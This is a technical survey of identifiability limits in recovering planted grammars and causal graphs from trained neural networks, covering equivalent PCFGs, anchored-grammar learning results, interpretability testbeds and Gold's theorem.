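# Identifiability limits on recovering grammars and causal graphs from trained models

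## Planted generators and what it means to identify one

A statistical model is identifiable when the distribution of its data determines its parameters. Identifiability matters for research on neural networks because in many experiments, researchers write a grammar or a causal graph, train a network on data sampled from it, and try to recover the grammar or graph from the network. Two different grammars can give every sentence the same probability, and two different causal graphs can give every observation the same probability. In those cases the data do not show which one the researchers wrote, and it is doubtful that a network trained on those data could show it either.

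The generator is the grammar, hidden-state machine or causal model that produced the training data. A planted generator is one the experimenters wrote themselves, so they know the true answer. An extractor is any procedure that takes a trained network and returns a grammar, machine or graph. A testbed consists of a planted generator, a network trained on its data, and an extractor.

### Why researchers plant the answer

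Microscope AI is a proposal to train a model purely to predict, then study its internals instead of deploying it. People would use what the model has learned about the data to make their own decisions. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) presented the idea, and Olah, an interpretability researcher, credits the name to Nick Cammarata. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) lists it as a way to get useful knowledge from AI without building agents that act in the world.

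Results so far are mixed. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) reports extracting a reusable algorithm for blood cell development from the internals of scGPT, a single-cell model, and finds it competitive with existing methods. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) describe both successes of this kind and failures, including networks that predicted planetary orbits accurately although probes of their internals found no Newtonian mechanics. They argue that interpretability explains the model rather than the world.

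Failures are hard to diagnose when nobody knows the right answer. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, asked why a model estimates the redshift of galaxies better when it has images as well as brightness measurements. They traced most of the gain to the first of the encoder's twelve blocks, but could not tell whether the computation matches no known operation in astrophysics or their tools were too weak to recognise the match. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) describes the same problem with language models, where it is impossible to work out why a method for finding features scores badly without a list of the model's true features, which nobody has.

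A known answer can even expose a bad scoring rule. Researchers often explain a network's behaviour by a circuit, a subset of its components and connections. They score the circuit by overwriting the signals from everything outside it and checking how well the output is preserved. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this score on small networks whose working circuits were known in advance, comparing each known circuit with altered circuits of the same size. On one task, when zeros replaced the outside signals, the worse circuit got the higher score in 72% of the pairs, even though it reproduced the network's behaviour 61 percentage points less well on average.

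### A grammar with four rules

A context-free grammar (CFG) is a set of rules, each of which rewrites one hidden symbol as a sequence of symbols, until only words remain. A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) attaches a probability to each rule, and the probabilities of all the rules for one symbol sum to 1. Here is a small one:

```
S → N V        1
N → old N      1/4
N → dogs       3/4
V → sleep      1
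```

Every sentence starts from S. The first rule turns S into N V, the second turns N into *old* N, and the last two fill in *dogs* and *sleep*. The result is *old dogs sleep*, with this derivation tree:

```
        S
       / \
      N   V
     / \   \
   old  N  sleep
        |
       dogs
```

The probability of the tree is the product of its rule probabilities, 1 × 1/4 × 3/4 × 1 = 3/16. A sentence with n copies of *old* has probability (1/4)ⁿ × 3/4, and these probabilities add up to 1 over all n. Each sentence in this grammar has one tree, but in other grammars, if a sentence has several trees, its probability is the sum of the trees' probabilities. The corpus contains only the words of each sentence, without the tree.

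### One testbed from start to finish

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, ran one of the best-known experiments of this type. They first wrote grammars with seven levels. In the hardest ones, the top level has a single root symbol and every other level has three symbols. The three symbols at the lowest level are the words. Each rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down.

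To sample a string, their program starts at the root and works down level by level, picking one of the available rules for each symbol uniformly at random, until it reaches the words. A string can have up to 3⁶ = 729 words, and the hardest grammar probably allows more than 10⁸⁰ strings. The program also records which hidden symbols are above each word, but the network never receives that record.

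Next comes training, with GPT-2, a transformer of twelve layers. The network reads the beginning of a string and gives a probability to each word that might follow. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that did follow. Suppose the grammar gives strings the distribution p and the network gives them the distribution q. The average loss on a string is then

H(p) + KL(p‖q).

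H(p) is the entropy of the strings, the unpredictability that remains even for someone who knows the grammar. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Training can lower only the second term. In Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements, the standard GPT-2 design reached a divergence of 0.00008 on one grammar and 0.00455 on the hardest. A variant that tracks relative positions reduced the divergence on the hardest grammar to 0.00043.

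The extractor was a set of linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained to predict a label from the network's internal activations. Here the label was the hidden symbol above a given word, and the probes' predictions matched the stored record almost perfectly.

Experimenters train a probe on labels they supply, so it tests whether the planted symbols are readable and does not find new ones. Allen-Zhu and Li chose grammars with what they call a "canonical representation", the neat layering by level, to get the cleanest result. They do not claim that the finding holds for all CFGs.

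Other extractors, such as sparse autoencoders, work without labels. These networks re-express activations so that only a few features are active at a time. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on three PCFGs and applied sparse autoencoders to them. In the transformer trained on a fragment of English, they found a feature that activates only on adjectives, a category in the planted grammar. But when they clamped the feature to various fixed values while the transformer generated sentences, the mix of adjectives, nouns and verbs hardly changed. Whether the extractor recovered the adjective category therefore depends on whether recovery requires the feature to affect the output or only to correlate with the category.

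### A causal graph with two variables

A causal graph is a directed graph without cycles whose arrows run from direct causes to effects. Each variable comes with a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes. Take X for whether a field has irrigation and Y for whether its harvest is good, with a single arrow X → Y:

| Field | Probability | Good harvest | Poor harvest |
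|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigated | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Not irrigated | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The chance that a field has irrigation and a good harvest is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the same multiplication gives the other three combinations.

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, built a testbed on a graph only slightly larger. A parent variable X takes the value + or − with equal chance, and each of two children, Y¹ and Y², independently copies the parent's value with probability p:

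P(x, y¹, y²) = P(x) × P(y¹ | x) × P(y² | x).

The researchers made three versions, with p at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and a separate set of six tokens for each. Each sample became three tokens in shuffled order. They trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on long sequences of these triplets. The token embeddings, the vectors that represent the network's input, separated parent from children. One direction in the activations encoded the evidence about X. When the researchers pushed the activations along it, the predictions for the parent and the unseen child shifted together roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes.

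The shuffling is meant to avoid a problem in earlier experiments, where each token depended on a token at a fixed earlier position, so a diagram of which positions the network attends to would match the causal graph by design. Mohammadpour and Franke distinguish causal mechanisms inside the model from causal structure behind the data, and finding the mechanisms does not automatically reveal the structure.

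### The formal definition

Let Θ be a family of generators, for instance all PCFGs with k hidden symbols, and let θ₀ be the member that produced the data. Hsu, Kakade and Liang (2018), in *Identifiability and Unmixing of Latent Parse Trees*, define the equivalence class of θ₀ as

S(θ₀) = {θ in Θ : μ(θ) = μ(θ₀)},

where μ(θ) stands for the averages that an observer could measure with unlimited data. For an observer who records whole sentences, μ(θ) amounts to the full distribution over sentences. For one who records only the first word of each, it is the distribution of first words, and the class is correspondingly larger. No algorithm can choose among the members of S(θ₀) on the strength of the data. The class also depends on Θ: Hsu and colleagues found PCFGs in general non-identifiable and some restricted variants identifiable.

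Under a strict definition, a generator is identified only if S(θ₀) contains θ₀ alone. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), a study of time series, uses a definition of this kind, requiring unique recovery of the true causal graph under stated assumptions. The variables in that study are all measured and already have names. Hidden symbols are neither measured nor already named, and for them the strict definition always fails. For example, swapping the names N and V throughout the four-rule grammar gives S → V N, V → *old* V, V → *dogs* and N → *sleep*. Every sentence keeps its probability because hidden symbols never appear in sentences. With k interchangeable symbols there are k! such renamings. None of them changes anything a linguist would care about, because the trees keep their shape and the same words still belong together.

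Identification can also fail at certain exceptional parameter values. *Latent tree models* (2017) works through a case with three observed variables that share one hidden cause. Let ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ be their correlations with that cause. In the simplest models, the correlation between observed variables 1 and 2 is ρ₁ρ₂, and likewise for the other pairs. If the pairs (1,2), (1,3) and (2,3) have correlations of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.25, then ρ₁² = 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.25 = 0.64. So ρ₁ is 0.8 or −0.8, and the sign depends only on how one labels the hidden variable. But if variable 1 is uncorrelated with the other two, while those two still correlate with each other, then ρ₁ = 0 and the data determine only the product ρ₂ρ₃, so a whole curve of values for ρ₂ and ρ₃ fits.

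That failure requires correlations of exactly zero. The parameter settings that produce them form a set of measure zero, like a line in a square, so a setting chosen at random will almost surely fall outside it. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) argues that such settings can therefore usually be ignored in data analysis. Hsu and colleagues accordingly call a family identifiable if S(θ₀) is finite for every θ₀ outside a set of measure zero. *Parameter identifiability of discrete Bayesian networks with hidden variables* (2014) uses a stricter standard, under which any two generic parameter settings with the same observable distribution differ only by a renaming. This standard is more useful because a finite S(θ₀) could still contain two generators with quite different structure.

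Experimenters choose planted generators deliberately rather than drawing them at random. A grammar like Allen-Zhu and Li's gives equal probability to a handful of rules and zero to all the other rules its symbols would allow, so it lies in a measure-zero subset of the PCFGs with those symbols. A theorem about generic parameters can fail on such a subset, so experimenters have to check whether the grammar they wrote is identifiable.

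### Three reasons why a generator may be missed

Attempts to recover a planted generator sometimes fail because of the network or the extractor, and a better network or extractor fixes the problem. For example, in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) could not get three-layer transformers to the lowest possible loss on a grammar that deeper ones learned. The other causes of failure lie in the data, and each would need a different remedy.

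One reason an extractor can miss part of a planted grammar is that the network has trained on too little data. Parley's grammar has three layers of rules and eight symbols at each level, and each hidden symbol has two rules that produce pairs and sixteen that produce triples. The triple rules alone generate 8 × 16¹³ sentences, more than 10¹⁶, while a network had trained on about 270 million sentences by the last checkpoint that Parley probed. Because the grammar is known, Parley could compute the entropy of the last word given all the earlier ones, which is a lower bound on any predictor's loss. The networks' loss fell towards this bound in stages. Early on, the networks used only the last few words, and the probes could read the most abstract hidden symbol only in the final stage. An extractor applied at the first checkpoint would have missed the top of the grammar, and further training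 on fresh sentences would have corrected this.

Data may also cover only part of the cases. Parley trained some networks on sentences built from triples alone. The rules that produce pairs never operate in that corpus, so a trillion more sentences from the same source would not reveal them, and identifying them requires a different source. Mohammadpour and Franke created a smaller gap by withholding, for one set of tokens, every case in which the network must infer the parent from both children. The networks handled the withheld cases by analogy with the other sets and did far better than chance, but their error there was about ten times their overall error.

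Exact equivalence is the reason that concerns the rest of this report, and no amount of data from the same distribution removes it. Compare the four-rule grammar with this one:

```
S → old S      1/4
S → N V        3/4
N → dogs       1
V → sleep      1
```

A sentence with n copies of *old* still has probability (1/4)ⁿ × 3/4, so the two grammars produce statistically identical corpora. But *old* attaches to the noun in the first grammar and to the whole sentence in the second, and no renaming turns one grammar into the other.

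The grammar in Parley's testbed has eight top symbols, and each sentence starts from one of them at random. Parley notes that for predicting words, this is equivalent to a single top symbol with all 8 × 18 = 144 of their rules. An extractor that returned the version with one top symbol would reproduce the distribution exactly but still fail a literal comparison with the grammar as written.

The same happens with the fields. A graph with the arrow reversed, Y → X, gives all four combinations the same probabilities as before if the probability of a good harvest is 0.5 and the probability of irrigation is 0.64 among fields with good harvests and 0.16 among the rest. But if a farmer irrigated every field, the share of good harvests would rise to 0.8 under X → Y and stay at 0.5 under Y → X. Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge a limit of this kind in their experiment, where the precise causal role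 of the parent can't be recovered. Their triplets show that X stands between the two children, but a chain from Y¹ through X to Y² can give every triplet the same probability as a common cause, and in the chain X is an effect of Y¹.

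## Grammars that generate the same strings

The two grammars for *old dogs sleep* agree on the probability of every sentence but attach *old* in different places. Grammars can agree in several ways, and it matters which kind of agreement an extractor is supposed to achieve.

Two grammars are weakly equivalent if they generate the same set of strings, and strongly equivalent if they also generate them with the same trees, up to renaming of the hidden symbols. Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1963 for grammars without probabilities. Two PCFGs can also be distributionally equivalent, which means they give every string the same probability.

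Distributional equivalence implies weak equivalence, because a PCFG generates exactly the strings to which it assigns probability above zero. Strong equivalence doesn't imply distributional equivalence, since two grammars can have the same rules with different probabilities. So an extractor has fully recovered a planted PCFG only if it returns the right rules and probabilities, up to renaming.

### Three grammars for strings of a's

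Here are three grammars with a single word, *a*:

```
Right-branching:   S → a S    p        S → a    1 − p
Left-branching:    S → S a    p        S → a    1 − p
Doubling:          S → S S    q        S → a    1 − q
```

Each of them generates every string of one or more *a*'s, so all three are weakly equivalent. To produce n *a*'s, the right-branching grammar uses its first rule n − 1 times and its second rule once, which gives the string probability pⁿ⁻¹(1 − p). The left-branching grammar uses its rules equally often and gives the same probability. With the same p, these two grammars are distributionally equivalent, but their trees for *aaa* branch in opposite directions:

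```
Right-branching        Left-branching

     S                       S
    / \                     / \
   a   S                   S   a
      / \                 / \
     a   S               S   a
         |               |
         a               a
```

To generate a string of n *a*'s, the doubling grammar uses the rule S → S S exactly n − 1 times and the rule S → a exactly n times, so each tree for the string has probability qⁿ⁻¹(1 − q)ⁿ. The string has one tree for every way of bracketing it completely into pairs. nLab's *Catalan number* gives the formula for the number of trees, which is 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 for strings of one to five letters. The probability of a string is the number of trees times the probability of one tree.

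| Number of *a*'s | Right- or left-branching, p = 1/4 | Doubling, q = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.188 | 0.141 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.053 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.025 |

No other value of q between 0 and 1 would make the doubling grammar assign the same probabilities as the branching grammars. In the branching grammars, each additional *a* multiplies the probability by p. In the doubling grammar, going from one *a* to two multiplies it by q(1 − q), but going from two to three multiplies it by 2q(1 − q). The frequencies of the three shortest strings are therefore enough to rule out one kind of grammar or the other.

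A network trained on sampled text is exposed to these frequencies as well as the set of strings. This data can provide evidence for a branching grammar over the doubling grammar, but not about whether the branching goes left or right.

Discarding unfinished runs when sampling from the doubling grammar can also hide its rule probabilities. Cohen and Johnson (2013), in *The effect of non-tightness on Bayesian estimation of PCFGs*, describe the grammar as a process in which each S either reproduces, with probability q, or dies out. If q is above 1/2, some derivations never end, and Chi (1999), in *Statistical Properties of Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars*, calculates that the finished trees then have a total probability of only 1/q − 1. At q = 3/4 that is one third, so discarding the runs that never finish makes every finished string three times as probable. The resulting corpus has exactly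 the distribution of the grammar with q = 1/4, and even a complete record of the finished trees would not show which of the two values the experimenters had used.

### One sentence with probability 1

Clark and Fijalkow (2020), in *Consistent Unsupervised Estimators for Anchored PCFGs*, mention an even barer case, a distribution that produces a single three-word string with probability 1. Let the string be *dogs chase cats*, and take this grammar:

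```
S → N X    r            S → Y M    1 − r
X → V M    1            Y → N V    1
N → dogs   1            V → chase  1            M → cats  1
```

*Chase cats* is a phrase when r is 1, and *dogs chase* is a phrase when r is 0. For values in between, the grammar sometimes builds one tree and sometimes the other. The sentence is the same for every value of r, so the equivalence class contains a continuum of grammars.

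One could dismiss this as an artefact of a tiny corpus. Hsu and colleagues asked how far the problem extends among PCFGs in general.

### Testing a whole family of grammars at once

Hsu and colleagues studied a family of PCFGs with k hidden symbols and d words. For a sentence of length L, their model picks a binary tree shape with L leaves uniformly at random. It then draws a symbol for the root, a pair of child symbols for each internal node, and a word for each leaf.

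The uniform choice of shape is an assumption that an ordinary PCFG doesn't make. In an ordinary PCFG, the shape results from the rules. For example, a noun symbol might turn into a word nine times out of ten, while a clause symbol nearly always splits. Hsu and colleagues note that their version corresponds to grammars in which every symbol has the same chance of splitting. The doubling grammar is one of these, so all its trees for a given string are equally probable.

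Their test for identifiability takes four steps.

1. Write each observable probability as a polynomial in the model's n free parameters.
2. Pick a setting of the parameters at random.
3. Compute the Jacobian matrix at that setting. It has a row for each observable probability and a column for each parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which that probability changes as that parameter changes.
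4. Compute the rank of the matrix, which is the number of independent rows. Answer "yes" if the rank is n and "no" if it is lower.

If the rank is below n, one can move the parameters in some direction without changing any observable probability, so the equivalence class is infinite. If the rank is n, every small move changes some observable probability, so no nearby setting is equivalent. Hsu and colleagues prove that checking one random setting suffices, because the rank takes its highest value everywhere except on a set of measure zero. If the rank at that setting is n, the equivalence classes are also finite once a set of measure zero is removed from the family.

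A small dependency model illustrates the test. A dependency model has no hidden symbols, and its arrows run directly from each word to the words that depend on it. Suppose the vocabulary is *a* and *b*, and every sentence has two words. The model draws a head word, then draws a dependent with a probability that depends on the head, then flips a fair coin to decide which goes on the left.

This model has three free parameters: the probability that the head is *a*, and the probability that the dependent is *a* given each of the two heads. But the coin makes *ab* and *ba* equally common, so the observable distribution has only two degrees of freedom, and the rank can't be 3. If 30% of the sentences are *aa*, 30% are *bb* and 40% are mixed, then *a* might be the head in all the mixed sentences, in half of them or in none. Hsu and colleagues found that their dependency models are identifiable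 from sentences of three or more words, and that the frequencies of word pairs are enough to identify them.

Counting parameters can wrongly suggest that a model is identifiable, although it is quicker than computing a rank. One restricted PCFG with two hidden symbols, four words and two-word sentences has about 10 parameters and 16 observable word pairs, but it is not identifiable because many of the 16 constraints are redundant.

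The general PCFG failed the identifiability test at sentence lengths 3, 4 and 5, even when the observer had the full distribution over sentences of the given length. Hsu and colleagues believe it fails at every length, but they did not prove it.

Two restricted PCFGs passed the identifiability test. In one, the model draws the left and right children of a symbol independently. In the other, it also draws both from the same distribution. If the vocabulary has at least as many words as there are hidden symbols, triples of words identify these models in sentences of three or more words, and pairs identify them in sentences of four or more. With a smaller vocabulary, the sentences have to be longer. For example, with three hidden symbols and a two-word vocabulary, triples suffice only in sentences of five or more words.

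Independence severely restricts a grammar. If X → A B and X → C D both have positive probability, then X → A D must too. Experimenters usually plant grammars with a handful of specific rules for each symbol, and such grammars normally break this condition.

The assumption about tree shapes also helps to make the restricted models learnable. Three words have two possible bracketings, and the model uses each half of the time. Take the variant with identical children. For each pair of positions in the sentence, a table records how often each pair of words fills them, in sentences weighted by the remaining word. There are three such tables, and each is an equal mixture of two out of three simpler tables that belong to a known tree shape. Adding two of the observed tables and subtracting the third leaves one of the simpler tables on its own:

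μ₁₂ + μ₁₃ − μ₂₃ = ½(Ψ₁ + Ψ₂) + ½(Ψ₂ + Ψ₃) − ½(Ψ₁ + Ψ₃) = Ψ₂

Hsu and colleagues then recover the parameters from Ψ₂ with standard matrix methods. They call the technique unmixing. It requires knowing the mixing proportions in advance, but in an ordinary PCFG those proportions depend on the unknown rules.

### When strings are enough

Clark and Fijalkow reached a positive result by restricting the grammars in another way. They considered grammars in Chomsky normal form, where each rule turns a hidden symbol into either two hidden symbols or one word, and added three conditions.

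A grammar is anchored if every hidden symbol produces at least one word, called its anchor, that no other hidden symbol produces. This condition excludes grammars with a category whose words all belong to other categories too. It also excludes the strings of *a*'s, because their grammar in normal form needs at least two hidden symbols that produce words, and a single word cannot anchor both.

A grammar is locally unambiguous if, for every rule, there is some sentence whose parse trees all use that rule at the same place. The trees may differ elsewhere. This condition excludes a rule if every sentence that can be parsed with it can also be parsed without it.

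A grammar is strictly upward monotonic if adding any rule in normal form would produce new strings. This condition excludes grammars that lack a rule whose absence cannot be detected from the strings. For example, if two hidden symbols occur in the same places, adding rules that let each produce the other's words would not change the set of sentences, so the condition forces the two symbols to be merged.

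In a 2021 summary, Clark and Fijalkow describe what their learning algorithm recovers under each condition. If the grammar is only anchored, the algorithm converges to some grammar that generates the right set of strings. If the grammar is also strictly upward monotonic, the algorithm converges to the right rules, though perhaps with the wrong probabilities. If it is also locally unambiguous, the probabilities are right too.

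For example, two sentences could be added to the earlier corpus so that it contains *yes* with probability 0.2, *dogs sleep* with probability 0.6 and *dogs chase cats* with probability 0.2. The single word *sleep* can then stand where *chase cats* stands, so it can anchor a symbol X that also produces *chase cats*. No single word can stand where *dogs chase* stands, so a symbol for that phrase would have no anchor. A grammar that groups *dogs* with *chase* could still produce these three sentences with the same probabilities, so only the anchoring condition excludes it.

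The weight of a rule comes from comparing contexts. A context is whatever comes before and after a stretch of words. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be anchors for the hidden symbols A, B and C, and let E(u) be the average number of times that u occurs per sentence. Then

weight(A → B C) = E(a) / (E(b) E(c)) × the minimum of P(l b c r) / P(l a r),

where the minimum runs over all contexts (l, r) in which *a* occurs.

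For X → V M, the anchors are *sleep*, *chase* and *cats*. *Sleep* occurs in only one context, with *dogs* before it and nothing after it. The weight is 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.2) × 0.2 / 0.6 = 5. Clark and Fijalkow scale their weights by the symbols on the right of a rule, so this is not yet a probability. Multiplying it by the average number of V's and M's per sentence, 0.2 each, gives 5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2 uses of the rule per sentence. X → *sleep* has 0.6 uses per sentence, so X turns into V M with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 1/4.

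In a larger grammar, a word such as *sleep* would have many contexts, and taking the minimum over them would matter. In some contexts, the sentence with *b c* may have additional trees that don't use the rule A → B C at that place. These trees can only raise the probability of the sentence, so every ratio is at least as large as the correct one. Local unambiguity guarantees that at least one context has no additional trees, and the ratio there is exactly right. If the rule isn't in the grammar, some context allows *a* but not *b c*, and the minimum is zero. For instance, *chase cats* can't replace *dogs* in *dogs sleep*.

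The logarithm of the weight is the pointwise mutual information of *b* and *c* minus a Rényi divergence. The mutual information measures how much more often *b* and *c* occur side by side than by chance, and the divergence measures how much the contexts of *a* differ from those of *b c*. Researchers had long used mutual information as a rule of thumb for finding phrases in text, and Clark and Fijalkow point out that their equation gives this practice some mathematical justification.

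They prove that two PCFGs that satisfy all three conditions and give every string the same probability are identical up to renaming of nonterminals. They also prove that their algorithm converges to the true grammar as the number of sentences grows without limit, but the simple estimator they analyse would need a very large sample.

### Simulations and child-directed speech

Clark and Fijalkow therefore tested a more practical variant. They made 100 artificial PCFGs at each of three levels of ambiguity, all with 10 hidden symbols and 1,000 words, and sampled a million sentences from each grammar. The variant used only the words immediately before and after a word as context, and they gave it the number of hidden symbols. It then refined its rule probabilities with a few rounds of the inside-outside algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts them to make the corpus more likely.

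To score a learned grammar, they drew 1,000 trees from the true one, kept only the words, and compared the learned grammar's best tree for each sentence with the original. They used a grammar estimated from the true trees as a benchmark. Accuracy fell gradually as the grammars became more ambiguous, and it fell more for the trees' labels than for their shapes. At the highest level of ambiguity, both the learned grammar and the benchmark were close to random guessing. The algorithm failed mainly on hidden symbols that rarely produce a single word, because their anchors were too rare for it to find.

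Clark and Fijalkow also checked how well the anchoring condition fits English. They used a corpus of speech to a child called Adam, in which other researchers had marked the phrases, and looked for the word that comes closest to being an anchor for each type of phrase.

| Type of phrase | Share that are one word long | Best anchor | Share of the word's uses that are this type of phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
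| Noun phrase | 0.70 | *he* | 1.00 |
| Adverb phrase | 0.84 | *already* | 1.00 |
| Verb phrase | 0.11 | *crying* | 0.82 |
| Prepositional phrase | 0.078 | *for* | 0.13 |
| Subordinate clause | 0.0046 | *if* | 0.0024 |

A perfect anchor would score 1 in the last column. Noun phrases and adverb phrases have one, verb phrases come fairly close, and clauses have nothing close to one. Clark and Fijalkow conclude that their approach could learn simple sentences but would need longer anchors for sentences with embedded clauses. Some finer categories also lack anchors. A category of English dummy subjects would have none, because *there* is also an adverb and *it* is also an ordinary pronoun.

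They point out that no PCFG of this simple type produces real language, which is a more basic problem. Researchers who plant a PCFG avoid this problem, but they still have to check whether their grammar satisfies the conditions.

### How both results can be true

Hsu and colleagues' finding that PCFGs are not identifiable is compatible with Clark and Fijalkow's finding that a large class of them is, because the two results concern different grammars. Hsu and colleagues' test covers almost every setting of the probabilities, with every possible rule allowed. An anchor word has a probability of exactly zero under every hidden symbol except one, so anchored grammars are among the measure-zero exceptions. Clark and Fijalkow add that the uniform choice of tree shapes makes Hsu and colleagues' grammars highly ambiguous.

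The simulations are harder to reconcile with the negative result. The artificial grammars contained every possible rule, so none of them satisfied the three conditions, and Hsu and colleagues would call their family non-identifiable. The variant still recovered much of their structure. Clark and Fijalkow attribute this to the grammars being nearly anchored, meaning that each hidden symbol had a word that almost always came from it. Many parameter settings give the same distribution over strings, but in such a grammar these settings all lie close together. If this is right, data can determine a grammar well enough for most purposes even when the grammar is not formally identifiable. Hsu and colleagues' rank test can't detect such cases because it shows only whether an equivalence class is infinite, not how far it extends.

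A planted grammar may or may not meet these conditions. The four-rule grammar for *old dogs sleep* does not. In normal form it has a symbol A for *old* and a rule N → A N. Adding the rule A → A A, which joins two *old*s into a unit, would leave the set of sentences unchanged, so the grammar is not strictly upward monotonic. The enlarged grammar also fails. It is not locally unambiguous, because every sentence with two *old*s also has a tree that doesn't use the new rule. This is consistent with the existence of a second grammar that gives the same sentences the same probabilities.

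The layered grammars of Allen-Zhu and Li and of Parley don't meet the conditions for a simpler reason. All their rules produce two or three symbols, so every hidden symbol turns into at least two words, and no single word can anchor it. Clark and Fijalkow's theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that these grammars, two of the best documented in this line of research, are identifiable. They may still be, because the theorem's three conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Failing them doesn't prove that another grammar generates the same strings with the same probabilities but different trees.

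### Longer rules

Clark (2021), in *Beyond Chomsky normal form*, extended the result to rules with one, three or more hidden symbols on the right, up to a limit r that the user sets. The start symbol no longer needs an anchor. Clark also replaced strict upward monotonicity with a weaker condition, which requires the grammar to contain every rule that could be added without creating new strings, unless two other such rules have the same effect when combined. The grammar must also have the fewest hidden symbols possible for an anchored grammar of its language.

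Clark proves that if two grammars in this class generate the same set of strings, they have the same rules up to renaming, so weak equivalence implies strong equivalence within the class. The set of strings therefore determines the trees, and the frequencies are needed only for the rule probabilities.

The class depends on r, the maximum number of symbols on the right of a rule, and raising r can destroy identifiability. For example, a language might consist of the strings *af*, *bh*, *bck* and *bcdf*, all equally common. If r is 2, *bcdf* has only one possible structure, b[c[df]]. If r is 3, *bcd* can also be a single phrase, because it stands before *f* just as *a* does, so *bcdf* can also have the structure [bcd]f. A grammar could then always give *bcdf* the first structure, always give it the second, or use any mixture of the two, without changing the strings or their frequencies.

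Some languages are outside the class for every r. Clark's example is {*ac*, *bc*, *bd*}, which has an English counterpart in *dog slept*, *sheep slept* and *sheep sleep*. In *sheep slept*, the sheep may be singular, as in *dog slept*, or plural, as in *sheep sleep*. If the three strings are equally common, the proportion of singular sheep in *sheep slept* can be anything from 0 to 100%, and more examples would not narrow that range.

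Checking whether a grammar is anchored is easy, but Clark suspects that no algorithm can check the other conditions for every grammar, so researchers may be unable to tell whether their own grammar belongs to the class.

### Adding information about the trees

Experimenters who hold the planted grammar can also release more than the words, up to the complete labeled trees. Chi proves that different rule probabilities then always give different distributions, as long as nobody rescales the distribution to make up for probability lost to derivations that never end. Anyone with the trees can estimate the rule probabilities by counting. If N appears 1,000 times in the trees and turns into *dogs* 750 of those times, the estimate for N → dogs is 0.75.

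Bracketed strings are easier to obtain. They show the shape of each tree without the names of the hidden symbols. The right-branching tree for *aaa* becomes (a(a(a))), and the left-branching one becomes (((a)a)a). One bracketed sentence is enough to decide between those two grammars. One is also enough for the two grammars of *old dogs sleep*, which bracket it as *((old dogs) sleep)* and *(old (dogs sleep))*.

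Brackets also make learning computationally easier when the learner makes queries instead of receiving a fixed sample. A membership query checks whether a string belongs to the language, and an equivalence query proposes a grammar and returns a counterexample if the grammar is wrong. *Learning of Structurally Unambiguous Probabilistic Grammars* (Fisman, Nitay and Ziv-Ukelson, 2022) cites a proof that learning context-free grammars from both kinds of query is as hard as certain central problems in cryptography. But when the queries concern bracketed strings, an algorithm by Yasubumi Sakakibara learns all context-free languages in polynomial time, as *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) describes. A later algorithm by Clark uses ordinary queries and learns only a subclass of these languages.

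Fisman and colleagues extended Sakakibara's approach to probabilities. Their learner receives the probability of each bracketed string it queries, instead of a yes or no. The most direct generalisation of the older method returned rules with negative weights for some PCFGs, so they restricted the method to structurally unambiguous grammars, in which each bracketed string has at most one labelling. For these grammars, their algorithm recovers both the rules and the probabilities in polynomial time.

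Brackets do not fully determine a grammar's labels. In any grammar, a symbol N can be replaced by two copies, N₁ and N₂, that have the same rules and occur in the same places. The bracketed strings and their probabilities stay the same, but the new grammar has one more hidden symbol, so it is not just a renaming of the original. There is also a practical limit on using this method to extract a grammar from a trained network. A network trained to predict words assigns probabilities to strings, so it can be used to answer ordinary membership queries, but it does not assign probabilities to bracketed strings.

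A single label for each sentence can also reveal much of a grammar's hidden structure. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) studies layered grammars like the one in Parley's testbed, with rules chosen at random. The learner receives each sentence together with the symbol at the top of its tree. Pairs of adjacent words that come from the same hidden symbol have similar correlations with that top symbol. The learner groups such pairs, and triples in the same way, and treats each group as a hidden symbol. It then rewrites the sentences using these symbols and repeats the procedure one level up.

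Parley and colleagues predicted that the number of sentences needed would grow as a power of the number of rules and the size of the vocabulary, which is far slower than exponential growth. The number that convolutional networks and transformers needed to learn to predict the top symbol matched this prediction. So the layered grammars, which have no anchors, are learnable when this label is added and the rules are chosen at random. The random choice matters because earlier work had shown, in the simpler case where all trees have the same shape, that tuning the rules to remove the correlations with the label makes learning practically impossible.

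### Gold's theorem

In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved the best-known negative result about learning grammars, which concerns a different limit. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting in which a learner receives an endless stream of strings from an unknown language and guesses the language after each string. The learner succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on a correct description. Gold showed that no learner can succeed for every regular language, even though regular languages are simpler than context-free ones.

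Strings of *a*'s show why. Suppose the unknown language is either one of the finite sets {*a*}, {*a*, *aa*}, {*a*, *aa*, *aaa*} and so on, or the infinite set of all strings of *a*'s. Suppose also that a learner succeeds on all the finite sets. If we show it *a* repeatedly until it guesses {*a*}, then *aa* until it guesses {*a*, *aa*}, and so on, the full stream contains every string of *a*'s. But the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so it fails on the infinite language.

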